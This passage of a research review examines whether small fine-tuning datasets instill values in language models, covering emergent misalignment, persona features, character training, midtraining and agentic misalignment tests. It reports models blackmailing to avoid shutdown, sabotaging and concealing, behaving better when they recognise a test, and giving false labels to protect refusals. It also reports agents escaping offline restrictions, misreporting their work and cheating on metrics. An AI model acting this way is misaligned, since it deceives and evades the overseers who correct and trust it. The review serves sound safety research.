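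Other evidence for this reading is weaker. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one and restored 97% of its preference for refusing. But the output layer computes the next token directly from that state, so copying it would restore most of the preference wherever in the model the damage was. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, found that models' prediction losses on harmful text before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.77 to 0.99, much higher than on ordinary text. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior without erasing it. But the correlation would be 1 even if fine-tuning had made every harmful text easier to produce by the same amount.

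On the other reading, refusal is a switch, and turning it back on is weak evidence about a model's values. This would explain why so few directions in the weights matter and why an example about computer security restores refusals about other kinds of harm. It also fits the finding that the base model, which had no safety training, became almost as safe as the chat model when its answers opened with an apology. The knowledge of harm from pretraining may therefore be what survives fine-tuning, and a model would have that knowledge even if it had no inclination to act on it.

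The two readings make different predictions about behavior that the recovery examples don't cover. Researchers could start with an assistant that tells harmless requests from dangerous look-alikes, notices hidden harm and stays truthful when it has a reason to lie. They would fine-tune it on harmless data until all of these had weakened, then train it on ten plain refusals and measure, for each one,

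share regained = (score after recovery − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score after fine-tuning).

If the examples restored the model's truthfulness under temptation as well as its refusals, that would be good evidence that they had reactivated a broader value. If only the refusals returned, or the model also began to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the switch would be the better explanation. If truthfulness had never weakened, refusals would be a poor measure of the model's values.

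The experiment would need two controls. The researchers should give the same ten refusals to the base model, because any gain it shared with the assistant couldn't come from a value left over from safety training. They should also train another copy of the assistant to refuse something arbitrary, such as questions about cheese, then weaken and restore that habit in the same way. If that habit came back just as easily, a quick recovery wouldn't show that a refusal rests on a value.

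## Whether small datasets change a model's general character

Ten examples can restore a model's refusals, but refusing is only one behavior. A model's general character also includes how it acts on subjects its training examples never mention. Small datasets can change that too, although the best-known experiments changed it for the worse.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. In each example, the assistant's code contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

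How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

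Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on nearly the same code, but with users requesting it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests the first model had learned more from what the flawed code implied about its author than from the code itself.

Later results make this control less clear-cut. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, after training on the course version, gave misaligned answers when test prompts included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. Nadaf repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found the reverse of the original order. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for copies trained on the course version.

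Datasets without code can have the same broad effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model told a user who needed quick money to rob a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect isn't just a loss of trained refusals.

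### Characters learned in pretraining

Pretraining text contains the words of patient teachers, con men and villains, and a model has to learn to predict all of them. On the persona account, it stores these characters, and fine-tuning raises the weight of one or a few. In a simple version,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ w(c) × P(answer | prompt, c),

where the sum runs over characters c and w(c) is the weight of each.

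Suppose a helpful assistant would add an unrequested flaw to 1% of programming tasks, and a saboteur would add one to 50%. Each flawed training example then multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 50. If those odds start at one in a million, four examples make the saboteur the more likely author, because 50⁴ is 6.25 million. A saboteur also lies and gives bad medical advice, so those habits become more likely too. If the user asks for flawed code for a course, both characters would write it, so the odds hardly change.

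Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into a small number of active features, in this case from a stock of 2.1 million. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. To test whether a feature affected behavior, they changed the internal state h to

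h′ = h + α × d,

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change.

One feature, called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. Different training sets activated different combinations of features, so the models did not all take on the same character.

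Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. Rewards carry much less information than written answers, yet this training still caused broad misalignment. The model sometimes referred to having a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. People who think almost everything is easy to instill after pretraining would expect this kind of result.

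### Recovery, and what it can leave behind

A small number of good examples can largely reverse the change. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. About 120 examples removed all the misalignment they could measure, apart from one ambiguous answer. A similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior didn't fully return to their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

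The simple formula doesn't predict such a fast recovery. With the figures above, each secure program would favor the helpful assistant by only 99 to 50, or about 2 to 1, and canceling 6,000 flawed programs would take more than 34,000 secure ones. Actual training doesn't accumulate evidence this way, because once a model gives the training answers a high probability, further examples of the same kind change its weights very little. The idea of weighted characters therefore helps explain why behavior spreads from one subject to another, but it isn't useful for calculating how many examples a change takes.

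Recovery may also be less complete than the usual tests suggest. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard test but still give misaligned answers when a prompt shared a feature with the insecure code, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt specified the Python format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned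 when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts.

### Blocking a persona during training

Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment needs a character that the model could already represent. In four unrelated fields, he had the Qwen model process the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Since the text was identical, the difference in the model's internal state had to come from the description of the speaker. The directions that captured most of this difference overlapped 657 times as much between fields as random directions would.

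He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its internal state at every step:

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h,

where the columns of U are the directions to remove. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. When he instead added the persona directions to a model that had never seen the bad advice, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

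This is good evidence that the model could represent a reckless speaker before anyone trained it to be one, and that emergent misalignment uses that representation. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so Nadaf can't tell whether he removed a tendency toward misconduct or the capacity to play a bad character. Removing the directions only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so the trained model may have had other ways to express it. All the results come from one model, which was already a finished assistant, so they don't show whether pretraining or post-training created the directions.

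### Complications for the persona account

Fine-tuning that gives the assistant a darker character may also make the model worse at playing other characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 characters, ten times per question. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent.

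Costa and Vicente conclude that training on harmful data damages a model's ability to represent distinct characters, in addition to any shift toward a bad one. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't fall detectably, so the damage was not a broad loss of ability. But much of the damage isn't specific to harmful data. Across four models, their measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code.

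Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, offer a different explanation for misalignment, which they think is caused by an inconsistency between what a model says and what it believes. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. After training on slightly wrong mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time, compared with over 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics. The trained models stated wrong answers, but on multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answers a higher probability.

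The researchers also taught the model false facts in two ways. Some training data came from a model instructed to assert the false fact, and the rest described a world in which the fact was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. The persona account, at least as researchers can now measure personas, didn't predict which kind would do more harm. Its defenders could reply that someone who keeps stating what they know to be false is a liar, and that dishonesty was among the traits that increased most in the mathematics and trivia experiments. But the two kinds of data looked alike when the researchers measured such traits.

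The form of the examples matters as well as the character they portray. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated misalignment features in open models. Many were stories about villains and domination. They paired 1,000 of these texts with suitable requests, had a language model tidy the formatting, and fine-tuned models on the result. This didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

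They then had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and answers inspired by the same documents. With this data, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones 9.6%. The misalignment rate was 4.0% when the requests and answers were inspired by random documents instead, so the villainous content did increase misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link a character from pretraining to the assistant role. Training on a villain's monologue may teach a model to write monologues without implying that the assistant is a villain. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the synthetic examples worked because they were formatted as requests and answers or because a model wrote them. The PALMS experiment slightly favors the first explanation, because its human-written answers also worked.

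### Training a character on purpose

If a small dataset can accidentally make a model worse, developers should be able to use one to give it a character they want. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this with three open assistants of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using a variant of Anthropic's constitution-based training. They created 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one that hides bad intentions behind helpful advice. For each, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

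A teacher model answered a set of prompts, including LIMA's, while following these statements. The researchers used DPO to train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The student then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those too.

To see what had changed, the researchers gave each model pairs of traits, told it to adopt one without revealing which, and had a judge infer its choice from the answer. They used 25,000 of these choices to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving character. After training, the models chose traits opposed to a character less often, even though the statements described only the desired behavior.

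The new characters were also fairly stable. In one test, the original assistant answered a question and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the trained model's character from its reply, and scored 0.86 to 0.95 (1 is perfect) after the full training, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 without the reflections and conversations. Instructions to drop any role-play also had less effect on the trained models than on models given only a system prompt describing the character.

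This is direct evidence that training can change a broad set of traits, but not that very little data is enough, because the model needed 12,000 transcripts in addition to the teacher's answers. Only the human description was small. Ten statements of 30 tokens each, at 2 bits per token, come to 600 bits, not counting the prompts the researchers also wrote for each character. The teacher and student had already learned enough about loving or malicious people to supply the rest.

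Maiya and colleagues describe the result as a change of manner more than content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. For these characters, at least, the example fits the view that only outward behavior is easy to instill. The malicious character did change the content, lowering Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 67% to 54%, probably because the statements describing that character included giving subtly misleading answers.

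### When expressed values shift

Ordinary instruction data can also change the positions a model takes, whether or not anyone intends it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen base models throughout post-training with 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. The researchers define a model's value on a subject as its average probability of taking each stance, so they measure the values a model shows rather than those that govern it.

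Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change, and did so early. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca's data, neutral answers hardly changed and supportive ones rose by 15 points. The models had taken on the tendencies of their data, as 72% of WildChat's relevant examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

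Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effects minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the small effects to the datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions and differed in style. When they built 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite positions, DPO raised support for immigration by up to 53 points. Preference data can evidently change a model's expressed values when the paired answers express different ones, but more ordinary comparisons may teach it little about values.

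### Good and bad character by the same route

If developers can use a small dataset to select a good character from those a model learned in pretraining, they or anyone else can select a bad one in the same way. Maiya and colleagues used one procedure to train both a loving assistant and a malicious one.

A model's general character can also change by accident. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. At 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already more active, though the usual test still detected no misalignment. GPT-4o's fast recovery after training on 120 secure programs doesn't prove that good character is easier to instill than bad, because it had been through extensive post-training before the researchers made it misaligned. The secure programs may have restored a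 character that took far more examples to establish.

### Whether selecting a character instills a value

Someone who thinks small datasets do change a model's general character can argue that a value's origin doesn't matter. If a model acts honestly in situations its fine-tuning never covered, it has a working disposition to be honest, whether that came from a thousand examples or from novels in the pretraining text. Persona training has had effects this broad. Training on advice about cars changed a model's answers about money, and training on a description of a loving assistant lowered a model's preference for arrogance. Learning a format wouldn't explain either result.

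The opposing case is that a selected character may last only in contexts that suit it. GPT-4o became much more malicious when asked for a Python string, even though nothing in that request calls for malice. A value that governs a model shouldn't depend on such details. Developers also can't choose everything that comes with a character. Pretraining text contains many honest people but few accounts of what an honest AI would do while managing a company's accounts unsupervised, and a small dataset may not determine what the model does in that situation.

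Reversing a model's value by retraining is weaker evidence that the model didn't hold it than reversing it with a prompt. Retraining changes the model's weights, much as an injury can change a person's brain, and a person whose values change after an injury may still have held the earlier ones. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so if it makes an honest model dishonest, the model's honesty depended on the situation.

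Researchers could test whether a small dataset changes a model's general character by training an honest character on one and putting the model in charge of a children's video channel, where a story about a faked moon landing would attract more viewing time. They would then repeat the test with the instructions written as an advertising brief, a film script or a block of code, without asking for fiction. Honest answers in every format would be evidence that selecting the honest character had instilled a value. If the model lied only when the instructions looked like an advertising brief, the researchers would have selected an honest character for some contexts and left another in place for the rest.

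## Whether good conduct in chat carries over to autonomous work

AI developers run real tests that follow the same pattern as the imaginary children's video channel. They give a model a job, some software tools and a reason to do something wrong, then see whether it does. These tests come closer than refusal tests to measuring whether a value governs a model's behavior, because the model has to give something up to behave well, such as its assigned goal or its own continued operation.

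### Blackmail and ethical advice

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed people in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, the model handles email and is instructed to serve American interests. The messages show that new leadership plans to shut the model down, and that Kyle, who will carry out the shutdown, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object to it, or threaten to reveal the affair.

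*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option an average of 22% of the time across three such tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. They then had the assistant answer such scenarios with extra instructions to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant behaved just as well in the new transcripts but explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

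In their most efficient dataset, the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked Claude for advice. Claude drafted an answer, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful choices |
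|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewriting | About 3 million | 19% |

The advice result is some of the best evidence that values take little data to instill. The three million tokens of training data are only four times as much text as LIMA's dataset. Training on advice changed what the model did when it had tools and its own shutdown was at stake. If fine-tuning taught only outward behavior, it should mainly have improved the model's advice. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the training answers, so it must already have known most of the ethics they contained. In these tests, a small dataset was enough to get a model to act on such knowledge, which pessimists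 had said would be the hard part.

However, the low figure leaves out the full post-training that Anthropic had already given Claude Sonnet 4 and the work people did to write the constitution. The rewriting mattered far more than the number of tokens, since the advice hardly helped without it.

Kutasov and colleagues think including reasons helped because a demonstration alone shows what to do but not why. In terms of the earlier two-goal calculation, a bare refusal to blackmail Kyle fits several motives about equally well, but adding reasons favors one of them.

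### A good score on a familiar test

The same research also supports the view that a little training can instill only outward behavior. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which hadn't trained on those scenarios. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment. In a more controlled comparison, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice scored better for overall behavior on an older automated audit than models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

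Sonnet 4.5's score may also have depended on recognizing the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The suppression could have affected the model in other ways, but the increase is what we would expect if the model behaved better when it recognized a test.

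Anthropic trained and evaluated its own models, wrote the constitution and designed the main tests, and Claude produced much of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of failures and can't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. They also found that, even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. They take this as a sign that the models haven't fully adopted Claude's character.

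### Explaining values before demonstrating them

If reasons are what carry over, developers could teach them before demonstrating any behavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document describing how a model should behave. After pretraining, they trained the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. They then fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrate the behavior.

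In a small experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. In the extra stage, which came first, one copy was trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy also preferred cheaper art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The cheese data were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one each model learned.

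They then wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Midtraining on this spec, followed by fine-tuning on ordinary single-question conversations, lowered the rate of harmful choices in agentic tests from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the midtraining, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%.

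Midtraining also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But the models had first trained on 41 million tokens of documents, so midtraining only moved much of the training effort to an earlier stage. With enough fine-tuning data that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without training on the documents.

Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training Claude on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. This partly supports Aydin and colleagues' proposal to teach values through narrative before a model becomes an assistant.

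Other groups have had less success. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AIs that choose well, and another on documents about AIs that choose badly. The two copies differed on questions close to those documents, but on agentic tests they performed about the same as each other and as a copy trained on neither set. OpenAI used fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a spec, and left out safety training afterwards, so the documents were not combined with demonstrations. The result therefore counts against midtraining on its own more than against Li and colleagues' combination of the two.

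In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) combined midtraining with fine-tuning and found that a small change in the fine-tuning data could largely undo the effect. Their models assign ships to trade routes and can either follow a charter of fair rules or maximize profit. After 190 million tokens of midtraining on the charter, they fine-tuned a model on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit, the figure fell to 13%.

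In conversation, the two versions were hard to tell apart. Both gave answers that showed knowledge of the charter and favored following rules over making money. But they responded differently to incentives. As following the charter became more expensive, the version without conflicting examples kept following it, while the other version abandoned it more often. An ordinary chat test would have missed this measurable difference between showing a value and being governed by it.

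Midtraining also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, and midtraining raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Because the setting is invented, the models can't draw on what they learned about honesty or fairness in pretraining. This makes the experiment cleaner but may also make these values harder to instill than familiar ones.

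### New failures in the summer of 2026

Developers had largely fixed the original blackmail scenario in newer Claude models, so Lynch and colleagues looked for failures that training hadn't targeted. They put models from six developers through simulated jobs, usually 20 times per model, and had GPT-5.5 classify the outcomes.

In one simulation, a research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model that hid anything, and it did so once. Many of the other models blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.

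In another simulation, a company founder wants help keeping investors from finding out about a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.5 was inconsistent even within this scenario, helping the founder in some runs, refusing in others, and in still others using his laptop to warn the investors.

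The study also tested whether models would report accurately on other models. A judge model read transcripts in which Claude had refused, for ethical reasons, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AIs. The judge had to label whether Claude had complied with the instructions it was given, and the correct label was always "no". When told that developers would use the correct label to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that the wrong label would be used this way, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. A stricter definition of compliance prevented most of the false labels, and an option to decline prevented many, but some Claude models still gave false labels when they could have declined.

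This result complicates both sides' positions. The judges sacrificed accuracy to protect something they treated as morally important, in a role far from ordinary chat. That looks more like behavior governed by a value than like good manners. But the value overrode honesty toward the people relying on the label. Developers therefore have to instill both values and priorities among them, and a dataset in which every dilemma has one clear answer won't teach those priorities.

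The numbers are a poor basis for ranking developers. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios using particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would make that model fail. They also chose the labeling transcripts based on concerns that Claude models tend to have. Twenty runs are enough to show that a behavior recurs, but not to measure how often it would occur in real use.

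### Ten failures and 2,400 examples

A study from August 2026 gives a more optimistic picture of how much data is needed to correct known failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design and test training methods for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about half an hour of training on one GPU, and the rules forbade copying from a stronger model.

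The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behavior. They also helped on a benchmark that the agents hadn't seen and on larger models. Most methods trained the model on its own outputs, so their gains can't have come from a teacher model. The gap closed least for sycophancy (26%) and concealing uncertainty (39%), which other researchers have also found hard to reduce with small datasets.

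The improvements may have come with losses in other abilities. The researchers discarded methods that clearly damaged them, but their check could miss a drop of around 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the early model to 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure.

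That comparison favors the small dataset because the early version had already received some supervised training on alignment, Sonnet 5 selected the data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and Anthropic's procedure has to cover far more than ten failures. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each of these failures needs its own huge dataset.

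It depends on someone having already identified and measured the failures. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes similar work at the research group Arcadia Impact, reports that automated runs often pursued a metric in ways that missed the purpose of the task. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the mistakes remaining in such work will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice.

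### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026 real agents also went beyond what people had authorized, though simulations can exaggerate a problem. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent called MJ Rathbun, which contributed code to a public software project. When a maintainer rejected its work, it published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

OpenAI had several such cases. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 20 an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged it after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that another experimental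 model had accessed an Australian health system's database.

On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it was also less likely to give up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this improvement and those problems.

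These cases show that good conduct in chat doesn't ensure good conduct in autonomous work, at least with current training methods. They don't show how large the gap is, because none of the reports gives the number of tasks in which an agent stayed within its limits, and a company that monitors its agents closely will find more violations than one that doesn't.

### Three explanations

Anthropic attributes the 2025 blackmail results to gaps in the alignment data. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training also improved its behavior in agentic tests,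 even though the model never needed the tools.

If this explanation is right, adding varied examples of good judgment while leaving the rest of training unchanged should reduce violations in situations the examples don't resemble. The advice dataset reduced blackmail in this way. The evidence would be stronger if an outside group found the same effect on tests that Anthropic had never seen.

Another possible cause is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for finishing a task, regardless of how. If overstepping a limit sometimes helps the model finish, training will make overstepping more likely. Baines and colleagues found some support for this. Midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous tasks without written reasoning. Models that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the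 charter and then chose profit.

Other results don't fit so well. OpenAI's midtraining experiment used reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, with no safety training, and scores improved during training on all its chat tests except blackmail, which had the strongest incentive to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues also saw alignment improve during reinforcement learning, but they had chosen tasks that target harmlessness, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding a model for finishing a job. They say their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

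To test this explanation, developers could save copies of a model throughout such training and put each copy in the same tempting situations. A steady rise in violations, largest where overstepping had earned rewards, would support the explanation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers give a model evidence that its grader rewards something its developer doesn't want. The model is seeking reward if it follows the grader rather than the developer.

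The remaining possibility is that more capable agents simply get into more situations where they could do harm. An agent that gives up early rarely reaches the point where exceeding its authority would help. The overall rate of violations is

violations per task = P(agent reaches an opportunity) × P(it oversteps, given the opportunity).

Suppose that in 5% of tasks, an older agent reaches a point where it could overstep, and that it does so in 20% of those cases. It then commits violations in 1% of tasks. A newer agent reaches such a point in 50% of tasks and oversteps in 4% of those cases, so it commits violations in 2% of tasks. That is twice the older agent's rate, even though the newer agent is one-fifth as likely to overstep when it could.

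*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a study Anthropic published in April 2026, found that teams of agents produced better but less aligned solutions than single agents did. If the teams and the single agents used the same models, training can't explain the difference, so something about the situation must. The situation could also explain GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence, but rewards could explain it equally well, since rewarding results is an obvious way to make a model persistent.

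A newer agent might commit more violations than an older one because of its greater ability or because of its training. Developers could separate these explanations by starting both agents at the same point in a task, just before an opportunity to overstep. If both then overstepped equally often, greater ability would account for the rise in violations. If the newer agent overstepped more often, its training would be the likelier cause, though it might also see ways to overstep that the older agent missed.
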